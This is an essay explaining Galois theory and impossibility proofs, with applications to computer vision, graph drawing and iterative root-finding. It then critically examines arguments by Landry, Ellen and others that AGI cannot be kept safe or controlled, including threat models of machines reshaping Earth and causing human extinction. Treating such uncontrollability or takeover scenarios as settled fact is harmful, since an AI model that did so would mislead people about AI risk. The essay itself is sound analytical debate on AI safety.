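The 60 are the even rearrangements, which are built from an even number of swaps, and they form the group A₅. Every commutator is even because it contains each of its two rearrangements once forwards and once backwards. The chain stops at A₅ because every cycle of three is a commutator of two other cycles of three. For example, let a send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let b send 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3. Doing a, doing b, undoing a and undoing b sends 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 2, and leaves 1 and 4 in place. Relabelling the numbers produces every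 other cycle of three in the same way. So if a group contains all of these cycles, its commutator subgroup does too, and combinations of them give every even rearrangement. The construction needs two cycles of three that share exactly one item, which requires five items, so it doesn't work with only four.

### Two quintics and a numerical answer

The Galois group of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 is all of S₅, which a theorem of Richard Dedekind makes quick to check. The theorem uses the polynomial's factors modulo a prime, meaning that only remainders on division by that prime count. If the prime does not divide the discriminant, a number computed from the coefficients (here 2,869, or 19 × 151), the degrees of the factors are the cycle lengths of some member of the Galois group. Modulo 2, the polynomial factors as (x² + x + 1)(x³ + x² + 1), so some symmetry swaps two roots and cycles the other three. Applying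 this symmetry three times leaves only the swap. Modulo 3, the polynomial does not factor, so another symmetry cycles all five roots. A swap and a cycle of five together generate all 120 rearrangements of the roots. The chain therefore stops at 60, and no radical expression, however long, equals a root of this equation.

The group of x⁵ − 2 = 0 is much smaller. The equation's roots are ⁵√2 and the products of ⁵√2 with the four complex fifth roots of 1. If we number the roots from 0 to 4 in order around a circle, each symmetry sends root k to root ak + b, counted modulo 5, with a from 1 to 4 and b from 0 to 4, which gives 20 symmetries. In a commutator the multipliers cancel, leaving only the five shifts from k to k + b. Shifts commute, so the chain of group sizes is 20, 5, 1 and the group is solvable.

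The first equation still has a real root, and it is easy to find. Newton's method starts from a guess and follows the tangent to the curve down to zero, which here means replacing x by

x − (x⁵ − x − 1)/(5x⁴ − 1).

Starting from 1.2, it gives:

| x | x⁵ − x − 1 | 5x⁴ − 1 | next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.28832 | 9.3680 | 1.169223 |
| 1.169223 | 0.01595 | 8.3446 | 1.167311 |
| 1.167311 | 0.00006 | 8.2836 | 1.167304 |

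The polynomial is negative at 1.16730 and positive at 1.16731, so a root must lie between them. Further steps give the root to as many digits as needed.

Abel's theorem rules out only a general formula in radicals, and the quintic does have an exact formula if we allow other functions. In 1858 Charles Hermite solved the general quintic with elliptic modular functions. His idea resembles a much older method that uses the identity cos 3θ = 4(cos θ)³ − 3 cos θ to solve certain cubics by looking up an angle, dividing it by three and taking the cosine. Hermite first used radicals to reduce the quintic to the form x⁵ − x − a = 0, which our example already has. He then found a number τ that corresponds to a, and built the roots from the values of a modular function at 5τ and at five points obtained by dividing by five.

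### The structure of the proof

A simpler puzzle has a proof of the same kind. The task is to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed, using dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so the dominoes cover equal numbers of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement of dominoes can cover it exactly.

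The proof needs a closed list of permitted operations, an invariant (a property that every result of those operations has), and a target that lacks the invariant. For the quintic, the operations are arithmetic and taking roots. Every number they produce from the rationals is a root of a polynomial with a solvable Galois group, and the roots of x⁵ − x − 1 are not. The proof that a compass and straightedge cannot trisect every angle has the same structure. These tools allow only arithmetic and square roots, so for any length they construct, the lowest-degree rational polynomial with that length as a root has a degree that is a power of two. Trisecting a 60-degree angle would require constructing cos 20°, for which that degree is three. A ruler with two marks on it also makes it possible to solve cubics, so the invariant no longer holds.

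An impossibility proof like the one for the quintic requires a fixed list of allowed operations, because adding a single operation can make the problem solvable. Anyone who claims that the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unsolvable in the same way would need a comparable list of the operations available to engineers.

No program can print a radical expression for a root of x⁵ − x − 1, because no such expression exists. This limit applies even to a single equation, whereas any single halting question can be answered correctly by a program that always prints "yes" or by one that always prints "no".

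The theorem also applies only to exact answers. Consider a neural network whose only operations are adding, multiplying and replacing negative numbers with zero. If its weights and inputs are rational, its output is rational too, so it can never be exactly √2. This is a valid impossibility proof, with a closed list of operations and an invariant, rationality, but it hardly matters to someone who needs only six decimal places.

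### Reconstructing a scene from images

Some programs do use the operations and the standard of success that the theorem assumes. Software that reconstructs a scene from photographs often has to work out how the camera moved between two of them. If it knows the camera's internal geometry, five points matched across the two images narrow the movement down to finitely many possibilities. David Nistér's 2004 method finds them by solving a polynomial of degree 10. *Using Galois theory to prove structure from motion algorithms are optimal* (Nistér, Hartley and Stewénius, 2007) showed that no exact method can solve the problem with a polynomial of lower degree.

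*Proving Optimality of Structure and Motion Algorithms Using Galois Theory* (Hartley, Nistér and Stewénius, 2008), the extended version, sets out the proof. The permitted operations are arithmetic, taking roots of any order, and solving polynomials of degree 9 or less. If the Galois group of a polynomial of degree n ≥ 5 contains every rearrangement of its roots, or every even rearrangement, then radicals and polynomials of lower degree cannot produce any of its roots. The researchers chose five pairs of points with small whole-number coordinates and derived the polynomial of degree 10. Using a computer algebra system, they found that its Galois group was S₁₀, the group of all rearrangements of ten roots.

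This shows only that one route to the answer is hard, since a better algorithm might avoid that polynomial. A reduction shows that no other route is easier. The answer to the camera problem is a table of nine numbers, and dividing one particular entry by another gives a root of the polynomial. Any method that found the table using easier operations could therefore find the root using them too, which is impossible.

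The same argument works for triangulation, where the software knows both cameras and wants the point in space that best fits its two observed images. "Best" means that the squared errors in the images have the smallest possible sum. The known method solves a polynomial of degree 6, and for one simple arrangement this is

3t⁶ + 60t⁵ + 294t⁴ + 612t³ + 579t² + 210t + 8,

with group S₆. So here too the existing method has the lowest possible degree.

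Programmers in this field also rely on the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine that is not among the operations Galois's theorem covers. Hartley and colleagues showed that the routine requires solving nothing harder than polynomials whose roots are all real. They then proved a stronger theorem that allows programs to solve such polynomials of any degree. The theorem applies if the target polynomial has at least one non-real root, as both of theirs do.

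They also proved that, for both problems, one example with the full group is enough to show that almost all inputs are equally hard, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw inputs at random from a continuous range. The halting theorem provides no comparable result about almost all inputs. But the coordinates in a computer are rational numbers, which also have probability zero in such a draw, so this result alone does not show that those inputs are hard. *A Galois-Theoretic Complexity Measure for Solving Systems of Algebraic Equations* (Duff, 2025) addresses this by using a theorem of David Hilbert to obtain lower bounds for rational inputs arbitrarily close to any given input.

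An exception can also be a case that engineers commonly build. Rydell, Bökman and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Reducing the Complexity of Geometric Vision Problems*, found that when two calibrated cameras have parallel image planes, a common arrangement for stereo vision, finding the best point requires solving only a quadratic. For other arrangements, they changed the error being minimised by weighting its parts differently, which lowers the degree from 6 to 2, so a short formula gives the answer. The formula minimises the weighted error exactly and the original error only approximately, and they proved bounds on the difference.

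### Measuring how hard a problem is

The number of solutions to a problem can be higher than the degree of the polynomial that a method must solve. The five-point problem has 20 solutions, but they come in pairs that share a 3×3 matrix, so degree 10 is enough. *Galois/monodromy groups for decomposing minimal problems in 3D reconstruction* (Duff, Korotynskiy and colleagues, 2021) uses Galois groups to detect when a vision problem splits into easier ones in this way.

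Duff turns the idea into a number, the Galois width. It applies to exact algorithms that use arithmetic and solve one polynomial after another. The Galois width of a problem is the smallest d for which such an algorithm can solve it without solving any polynomial of degree higher than d. For a polynomial of degree n whose Galois group contains all rearrangements of its roots, the width is n, except that a quartic has width 3 because we can solve it with a cubic and some square roots.

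Locating a camera from three known points in the scene has eight solutions but a width of only 3. Using three known lines instead also gives eight solutions, but the width is 8, so no comparable shortcut exists. The gap is largest for four cameras with lens distortion and 13 points, a problem with 3,584 solutions and a width of 28. Researchers have built a solver for it that follows 28 solutions and recovers the rest from them. These calculations matter in practice because matched points are often wrong. *Numerically Computing Galois Groups of Minimal Problems* (Duff, 2025) explains that software therefore solves the same small problem for many random samples of the data and keeps the solution that the most points support.

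Computing the groups is a numerical task. If we vary the inputs of a problem continuously around a closed loop, the solutions move too, and some may have changed places when the inputs return to their starting values. These rearrangements form the monodromy group, which is contained in the Galois group. A program following one solution may jump to a neighbouring one and record a rearrangement that never happened. Duff and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Galois/monodromy Actions via Homotopy Graphs*, prevent this by enclosing each moving solution in a series of small boxes that provably contain no other solution. They applied the method to the three-point and five-point camera problems, whose widths are 3 and 10. A program may miss some rearrangements, but the certified ones still give a valid lower bound on the width, because a subgroup never has a greater width than the whole group.

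### Drawing graphs

A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines. Software for drawing graphs often treats them as physical systems. In Fruchterman and Reingold's popular method, all vertices repel one another, joined vertices also attract one another, and the program moves them until the forces balance. The equations for this balance are algebraic, but programs almost always solve them by repeated approximation. Bannister, Devanny and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Galois Complexity of Graph Drawing* whether approximation was necessary.

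The paper's smallest example is a path of four vertices drawn in a straight line. The cube of the distance between the middle two vertices satisfies a quintic. Factoring a version of that quintic modulo 5 and 7 shows, by Dedekind's theorem, that its Galois group is S₅, so no program restricted to arithmetic and radicals can output the exact drawing. Other common methods fail on graphs almost as simple.

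| Problem | Degree of polynomial | Galois group |
|---|---|---|
| Camera movement from five points | 10 | S₁₀ |
| Triangulation from two images | 6 | S₆ |
| Fruchterman–Reingold drawing, 4 vertices | 5 | S₅ |
| Kamada–Kawai drawing (springs between all vertices), 4 vertices | 14 | S₁₄ |
| Spectral drawing (from a matrix of the graph), 9 vertices | 8 | S₈ |
| Circle packing (touching circles as vertices), 16 vertices | 8 | S₈ |

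Letting the program solve polynomials up to some fixed degree does not help in general. Bannister and colleagues show that, for certain rings of n vertices, the degree needed for the usual circular drawing grows at least in proportion to n^0.677. They leave open the case where a program can use both radicals of any order and polynomials of a fixed degree.

These proofs explain why the software lacks exact radical formulas for such drawings. They explain less well why programmers prefer approximation, since even the quartic formula is clumsy enough that many would approximate anyway. Programs can still draw graphs despite the theorem, and approximate spectral methods can handle tens of millions of vertices.

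### Solving equations by iteration

None of these proofs include Newton's method among the permitted operations, because it repeats a step without end and approaches a limit. The method does not always converge, however. If we start it from 0 instead of 1.2 on x⁵ − x − 1, it gives −1, then −0.75, 0.087, −1.000, −0.750 and 0.083, and it keeps cycling this way forever.

Doyle and McMullen (1989), in *Solving the quintic by iteration*, asked which equations an iterative method can solve reliably. Each of their algorithms repeatedly applies a fixed rule to a single complex number. The rule uses only arithmetic on that number and the equation's coefficients, and the iteration must converge for almost every equation of the given kind and almost every starting point. Newton's method meets this requirement for quadratics and for extracting roots, but not for general polynomials of degree three or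 higher. An algorithm may also pass its result to another, forming a tower of algorithms.

Towers of iterations can solve exactly those equations whose Galois groups break down into commutative pieces and copies of A₅. A reliable iterative rule is the same for almost all inputs, apart from a change of coordinates, so the symmetries it can handle must form a finite group of transformations of the sphere. The only such groups are the rotations of a regular polygon, with or without turning it over, and the rotations of the tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron. All are solvable except the last, which has 60 elements and is the same group as A₅, where the chain for the quintic stops.

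The general quintic meets this condition. Doyle and McMullen give an explicit algorithm for it that uses a rule built from the 12 corners of an icosahedron. From almost every starting point, the rule leads to one of 20 points, arranged like the corners of a dodecahedron, and the algorithm computes the roots from there. The general sextic (degree 6) fails the condition because the 360 even rearrangements of its six roots form a group that cannot be broken down further, so no tower of these algorithms can solve it.

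Computers routinely find the roots of sextics despite this result, because a practical program can detect that it is looping and try a new starting point, which a fixed rule cannot do. Michael Shub and Stephen Smale had already constructed reliable iterations for polynomials of every degree by allowing the rule to treat the real and imaginary parts of a number separately. Doyle and McMullen suggested updating more than one number at a time, and *Solving the sextic by iteration* (Crass, 1999) solves the sextic with a rule that updates two.

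## Arguments that no engineering method can succeed

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be kept safe, for much the same reason that the general quintic cannot be solved by radicals. His essay *Galois theory as applied to the hypothesis of AGI terminal extinction risk mitigation* compares its proof technique to Galois theory and says that it also has some aspects of Gödel's theorem. Landry holds that we can know today, with complete certainty, that no present or future engineering method can stop AGI from eventually causing human extinction. Remmelt Ellen, who has run research programmes in AI safety, has explained and defended the argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post.

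### Landry's argument

The core of the essay has four steps:

1. Engineering works only by applying cause and effect, in ways that some combination of mathematics and computer science can model.
2. Modelling combines a definite set of operations, which puts inherent limits on what anyone can model or predict.
3. There are therefore inherent limits on the outcomes that engineering can achieve.
4. AGI safety is beyond those limits, for every combination of the operations and every extension of them.

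The essay singles out AGI because such a system acts in many domains and can modify itself. Landry calls the process by which the system learns and changes "effectively arbitrary" and therefore considers it subject to limits like those of the halting problem and Rice's theorem. He concludes that it is undecidable whether the system's builders alone have determined all its aims.

However, engineers can often succeed without a model. People bred dogs for thousands of years with no theory of inheritance, by keeping the animals they liked. A limit on modelling is therefore not automatically a limit on what people can make. Landry's side responds with the good point that dog breeders could recover from their mistakes. As Ellen points out, nobody gets a second try after human extinction. Developers can still learn by trial and error from weaker systems, but they have to hope that the lessons carry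 over to stronger ones.

Controlling something also doesn't require predicting it in detail. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without predicting the weather, because it only has to measure the temperature and respond. Ellen replies that feedback has its own limits. To keep its effects safe, an AGI would have to detect and model its surroundings, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its values and correct its actions, and errors at each stage would compound. He is right that control is always incomplete, since no real control system is perfect. But a thermostat works well enough with a sensor that is off by half a degree. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the available control is at least as great as the control needed. The answer depends on quantities that do not appear in the theorems of Gödel, Galois and Turing.

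Step 4 is the weakest inference, because every set of tools has limits and can still solve many problems. For example, arithmetic and roots are enough to solve every quadratic, but not x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. To show that engineering cannot make AGI safe, Landry needs a reason specific to AGI safety, just as Galois's criterion gives a reason specific to that quintic.

### The exchange with Paul Christiano

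Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, replied to the essay on LessWrong. He said that he had read Landry's work only lightly, but that he understood the mathematics and was "very much in the market for" an argument of this type. He objected that the essay kept alluding to limits without explaining what they were. In his view, the theorems were "at best an allegory" for the argument, and the problems that people care about were obviously not undecidable. He agreed that an AI system's long-term effects are hard to foresee, but said that the same is true of having a child and that the essay did not explain the difference. He concluded that the scientific community would probably consider the writing crankery, though he allowed that this might reflect a blind spot.

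Christiano is right about undecidability in the technical sense, since a yes-or-no question about one particular system is always decidable. But this is not very reassuring, because a decidable question can still be too hard to answer in time.

Ellen replied to the comparison with a child that children need the same air, water and temperatures as other people, while artificial hardware does not. That is a separate argument about physical needs, discussed below. On the question of certainty, Landry cited perpetual motion machines, which conservation laws rule out. Christiano granted that calling those 100 per cent impossible would be a forgivable exaggeration. But the conservation of energy is an exact law with enormous experimental support, and no comparable law connects AGI with extinction.

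Landry also traced both physics and logic back to symmetry, and claimed that every permitted step in a proof has an inverse that is also permitted. The claim about proofs is mistaken. If x = 2 then x² = 4, but we cannot infer x = 2 from x² = 4, because x might be −2.

Both men suggested that a reader with Christiano's standards would have dismissed Gödel too, but the history does not support this very well. Gödel announced his first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, saw its importance at once and had independently worked out the second theorem by November. Gödel's full proof appeared the following year, and other logicians could check it line by line.

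Ellen's charge of a double standard is more serious. Christiano had written that he felt it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment, meaning AI systems that work against what people want. Ellen objected that readers accept a feeling as grounds for optimism but demand a rigorous proof from a pessimist. Christiano, though, had presented his view as a hunch, whereas Landry claimed certainty. Ellen also argued that the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to build the machine. Nobody has proved that AGI can be kept safe, and refuting Landry would not prove it. It is also reasonable to ask for more evidence from those who want to risk everyone's lives. But this is an argument for caution, which people can accept without believing that safety is impossible.

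The dispute resumed in the comments on Ellen's *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post about a protest group that wants to halt AGI development. A critic accused Ellen of claiming to have a full mathematical proof that safe AI is impossible. Ellen denied claiming this. He called the comparison with Gödel and Galois "a pedagogical device" that gives people who know those theorems a rough idea of how Landry reasons. He explained that he and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead of "proof" because most readers take "proof" to mean a mathematical one. The misunderstanding was natural, since Landry's essay had referred to "our proof". On Ellen's account, the comparison is only an analogy, so Landry's conclusion still needs its own proof.

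### What a proof like Galois's would need

Comparing the two cases part by part gives an idea of what such a proof would have to contain.

| | The quintic | AGI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | arithmetic and taking roots | any combination of modelling operations, and any extension of them |
| Invariant | a solvable Galois group | not identified |
| Target | a root of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 | an AGI that never causes human extinction |

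The words "any extension" are a problem for the analogy, because Galois's proof depends on a closed list of operations. A proof covering every possible extension would have to show that no new operation, including ones nobody has thought of yet, could produce something without the invariant.

Turing's work offers the best hope of doing this. Suppose the permitted operations are everything a computer can do. The Church–Turing thesis then gives good reason to think that the list contains every mechanical method. But such a broad list makes a result like Galois's much harder to get. Any design for an AI system can be written as a finite text, and for every finite text there is a program that prints it. So if even one safe design for an AGI is possible, some program outputs it. Landry's conclusion therefore requires that no safe design exists.

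Landry's claim has the single-problem form, in which every method fails at the same task, here building a safe AGI. Rice's theorem has only the every-method form, in which each method fails on some problem, so it cannot establish Landry's claim.

Undecidability even counts against the conclusion Landry wants. If no AGI design were safe, a checker that always printed "unsafe" would be right about all of them, so their safety would be decidable. If their safety is undecidable, some of them must be safe.

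A weaker claim is that safe designs exist but nobody can ever recognise one. A commenter on *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* (2023), a LessWrong post about whether alignment is provably impossible, noted that a result like the halting theorem would not establish this claim either. The halting theorem shows that no method works in every case, whereas this claim requires that nobody can prove any positive case. The commenter knew of no such result, but Gregory Chaitin proved one about the complexity of texts. The complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For every sound formal system with enough arithmetic to state such things, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular text has a complexity greater than L. Yet all but finitely many texts have a complexity greater than L.

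So it is possible to prove a theorem that no positive case is provable. To apply Chaitin's result to AGI, someone would need a reduction that turned any proof of an AGI's safety into a proof that some text has complexity above L. That would require exact definitions of AGI and safety. The result would also hold for only one formal system at a time, since a stronger system can have a larger L.

### Predicting a program without running it

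In the comments on *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, Landry cites Chaitin to argue that most programs are already in their simplest form, so nobody can find out what they will eventually do with less computation than running them takes. An AGI is part of the world it is trying to predict, and it has no shortcut either. Landry infers that it cannot reliably foresee the effects of its own actions or keep its goals stable.

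Another commenter objected that anyone can add a useless line to a program, so many programs are clearly longer than they need to be. The result Landry seems to have in mind is about texts chosen at random. There are too few short programs to produce them all, so fewer than one text in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Programs that people write and use are very different from random texts.

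Another error in the argument is confusing a program's length with its speed. One program might add up the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, while another multiplies 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halves the result. The second is much faster, whether or not either is the shortest program that gives the answer. Some computations provably have no large shortcut. But safety seldom depends on knowing a system's whole future. An engineer can be confident that a bridge will stand without predicting the movement of every molecule in it.

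### A theorem that does limit engineers

In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen offers a better comparison than Galois theory, the CAP theorem from computer science. The theorem states that a database that keeps copies of the same information on several machines cannot guarantee all three of consistency (every reader gets the latest value), availability (every request gets an answer) and continued operation when the network between the machines breaks.

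In the proof, two machines hold copies of a bank balance and the connection between them fails. A customer withdraws money at the first machine, and someone then asks the second machine for the balance. The second machine has received the same messages as it would have without the withdrawal, so any answer it gives will be wrong in one of the two cases, and if it waits, it is not available. No program can avoid this, so engineers have to choose which property to give up.

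Ellen thinks a theorem similar to the CAP theorem may hold for AGI. Under it, we could have machinery that keeps learning and acting autonomously across domains, or a control system that keeps the machinery's effects within the range humans can survive, but never both. This is at least the right kind of claim, since it is about one task that no method can accomplish. But the CAP theorem's properties are defined exactly enough for a contradiction to follow in a few lines, and nobody can derive one from "autonomous" and "enough control" until someone defines them just as exactly.

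Ellen reported that Landry was working on a mathematical model of this with Anders Sandberg, who is known for his work on the long-term future of humanity. The critic in the same discussion had read the research proposal and did not expect the paper to be crankery, but thought it would prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that the best and simplest controller of a system must in a certain sense be a model of it. The critic predicted that the paper would be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong. Ellen answered that both theorems do establish limits to control.

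The proposed "hashiness" model is named after hash functions, which turn a text into a number so that changing one letter changes the number completely. If the effects of an AGI's actions on the world were like that, with lethal and harmless actions thoroughly mixed together, a control system simpler than the world could not tell them apart. The model would be used to study how mixed these actions are and whether any control system could distinguish between them.

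Such a model could be informative, but it would have to account for an AGI that avoids actions whose effects it cannot predict. A cook who cannot tell which unfamiliar mushrooms are poisonous can still buy ordinary ones. The argument would need to show that an AGI cannot do its work or survive using only the actions it understands.

### What machines need from their environment

Ellen's main argument, in the essay *The Control Problem* (2023), does not depend on any of these theorems. It concerns machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without human help. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones, and parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that favour their own production will become more common. Making and running these parts requires different conditions from those humans need. Melting silicon, for example, takes more than 1,400 °C, and chips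 run best when very cold. Ellen argues that over decades or centuries this selection would push conditions on Earth outside the range in which humans can live, whatever goals the machines started with. He calls the process substrate-needs convergence.

One commenter on *The Control Problem* found this a valuable way of thinking about the risk but denied that the outcome was logically necessary. The commenter argued that machines have the rest of the solar system to use, and that societies can resist an incentive for a very long time, as India's Hindu majority has by never accepting the use of cattle for meat. Ellen replied that machines have no single will, so even if some left for other planets, others would stay, and selection would favour those that used the Earth. He rejected the comparison with cattle because it is not about self-sufficient machinery.

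The argument depends largely on how well machines can correct errors. Selection needs variation that passes from one generation to the next, and digital copying can make accidental changes extremely rare. Ellen answers that error correction removes only the harmful variants it can detect, so the others can still spread. An AI system that cared about people would have a strong reason to look for those too. Nobody can determine from logic alone whether error correction would keep harmful variants from spreading.

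The commenter concluded that such considerations show at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also be reason enough to restrict AI development by companies, and he is right. An argument for a ban needs evidence that the danger is large and that people are unlikely to prevent it by other means, but it does not need a theorem.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

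Landry fears an AGI that nobody can control, but the entrepreneur and scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In their view, human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system, and mathematics cannot model such systems in a way that would let a computer do what they do.

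Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts and the ways they affect one another keep changing, its surroundings constantly intervene, and its past behaviour provides no stable probabilities for what comes next. A brain is complex in this sense, whereas a mechanical clock is only complicated, because its many parts and their interactions stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that equations cannot describe a complex system well enough to reproduce it. They think machine learning fails too, because it relies on samples, and no sample of a complex system's past is representative of its future. Conversation is one of their main examples, because what a remark means depends on the speakers' histories and intentions, which change as the conversation goes on.

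The usual reply is that we can build an intelligent system without modelling a brain. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything. Language model developers trained networks to predict text, adjusted them to do better on various tasks, and kept what worked, all without writing down equations for the nervous system.

Landgrebe and Smith can respond that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, if only of its training data, and so has the limits that all models have. But a model can be useful without being exact. Nobody can model the weather exactly, yet forecasts for the next few days are useful. To converse as well as people do, an AI system would not need an exact model of the person it was talking to, since people don't have one either. The argument is more convincing against an exact computer copy of a particular person's mind, but most definitions of AGI require much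 less than that.

The argument also rests on a judgement about what mathematics can describe, and new methods or new machines might overturn that judgement. It is not a theorem like the Abel–Ruffini theorem, because it has no closed list of mathematical methods and no invariant that they all preserve.

### The search for an impossibility proof

Someone who rejects all of these arguments might still want to look for a sound one, and *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, by a LessWrong user called Jeffs, gives a reason to. During the Manhattan Project, physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. Jeffs asks us to imagine they had found that it could. Governments would then have had an overwhelming reason to secure the world's uranium, watch for enrichment plants and punish anyone who built one. A clear proof that alignment is impossible might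 have a similar effect on the regulation of AI.

The post proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for such a proof, along with definitions of "AGI" and "alignment" sufficient for a judge to decide whether someone had won. If no proof is possible, nobody wins, and the failed attempts might still suggest how alignment could work. In the comments, Jeffs agreed that a proof that alignment is possible should also win.

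One reader doubted that alignment could be impossible, since we could in principle simulate the wisest and kindest people at 10,000 times normal speed. Jeffs replied that such people might face new temptations as their power grew, and said the aim was to show that nobody can *guarantee* alignment at every level of intelligence.

This makes a proof easier to find but weakens the comparison with the atmosphere. The physicists compared the energy fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy the hot air would lose, so their result was about what would happen in a particular explosion. A proof that nobody can guarantee safety would not show how likely a disaster is. Flying, for example, is very safe even though nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash.

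A later comment tried to state the problem precisely. Given full access to an AI system, including its training history, can any procedure extract the complete criteria by which it will choose its actions in every situation? The literal answer is yes for any system that is a program, because a copy of the program and its current data already determines every choice it will make. But people want a description they can understand and evaluate, and a theorem about whether such a description can be extracted would need a definition of understanding.

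Several commenters doubted that an impossibility proof would change what companies do. One imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the proof's assumptions did not apply to the company's system. Another pointed out that nearly all disaster scenarios involve someone willing to launch an AGI without mathematical assurance. Such a person, the commenter argued, would hardly stop on learning that assurance was impossible, especially if 99.9 per cent confidence still seemed attainable. If the world had already agreed that nobody may launch an AGI without a proof of safety, most of the political battle would be over.

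A third commenter recalled how people responded when Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, supply and demand can balance in every market at once. Some used the proof to dismiss competitive equilibrium as a guide to economic policy, because the conditions are demanding and unrealistic, while others took it as support for real markets.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's 2021 survey concluded that deductive results rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, but companies have continued to build more capable systems. A sharper theorem might still help by making it harder for executives to promise guarantees they cannot give.

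Some of the most pessimistic people in the field don't claim that aligning AI is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a long list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, but writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. He fears that they will have to get it right on the first critical try, without the textbook.

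## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

Long before anyone argued that safe AI was impossible, people used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine could match the human mind. Turing (1950) called this argument the mathematical objection and answered it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

Turing preferred to state the objection with his own theorem, which is directly about machines. Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions. As in the halting proof, we can build another machine, D, that asks M "Will D ever answer 'yes' to anything?" and answers "yes" exactly when M answers "no". Either answer from M would be wrong, so M can avoid a mistake only by giving no answer. According to the objection, the human intellect has no such disability.

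Turing replied briefly that people had only asserted this, "without any sort of proof". He admitted that we feel a genuine superiority when a machine fails a question, but pointed out that we often give wrong answers ourselves and that each victory is over only one machine, since another may be able to answer the question that defeated M. If M stays silent for ever, the right answer is "no", because D never gets the reply it needs. But to give that answer, an onlooker has to know that M will stay silent, and waiting can't establish that.

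### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that Turing's reply missed the point. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am a machine, M.
2. The arithmetical statements that M can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system F, which is consistent and contains simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so M cannot produce G as true.
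4. I can see that G is true.
5. So I can do something that M cannot, and I am not M. Since M could be any machine, I am not a machine.

Lucas defends step 2 by pointing out that a machine has only a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. We can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, so that a record of the machine's operations is a formal proof. He allows the machine to choose randomly, but only among permitted steps. In a later retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) grants that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more naturally to machines, but explains that Gödel's "gave me something more". Gödel's theorem supplies a definite sentence and, if F is consistent, a reason to think the sentence true.

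If the argument works, it refutes the view that the human mind is a computer. It would also refute "strong artificial intelligence", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* defines as the view that a machine could in principle have all our cognitive abilities.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. His opponent, the mechanist, names a machine, and Lucas names something it cannot do. If the mechanist adds G to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a built-in procedure for adding Gödel sentences endlessly has one that the procedure never adds. It therefore doesn't matter to Lucas that each victory is over a single machine. He is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better, and one difference is enough to show that they are not the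 same. This is a good answer to Turing's point about petty triumphs, but it doesn't address his first point. Steps 1 to 3 can apply Gödel's theorem literally to a machine, but step 4 is about a human being, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection to step 4 in conversation with Lucas before the paper appeared. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F proves this conditional too, so M can establish it just as a person can. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent.

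People have been wrong about whether a system is consistent. In 1893 Gottlob Frege began to publish a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it was inconsistent. Anyone who had applied step 4 to Frege's system before Russell's letter would have declared its Gödel sentence true. The sentence is false, because it is true only if the system does not prove it, and an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

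Lucas replies that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency within the system itself. He says we may go outside the system and use informal arguments, and he thinks it "both proper and reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency". He later cited Gentzen's consistency proof for arithmetic as an example of going outside the system. He also suggests that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

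The encyclopedia's answer to the last suggestion is that having to assume something does not make it true. It adds that although we can step outside Peano arithmetic, it isn't clear how we could step outside ourselves. If I am M, every argument I could give, formal or informal, is something M does. Suppose one of those arguments leads me to assert Con(F), the arithmetical sentence stating that F is consistent. By step 2, F then proves Con(F), and by the second theorem F is inconsistent. So if I confidently assert Con(F), either I am not M, or I am M and my reasoning contains a contradiction. My confidence fits both explanations equally well. Lucas is right that "for a mind which is not a machine no such conclusion follows", but whether the mind is a machine is the question at issue.

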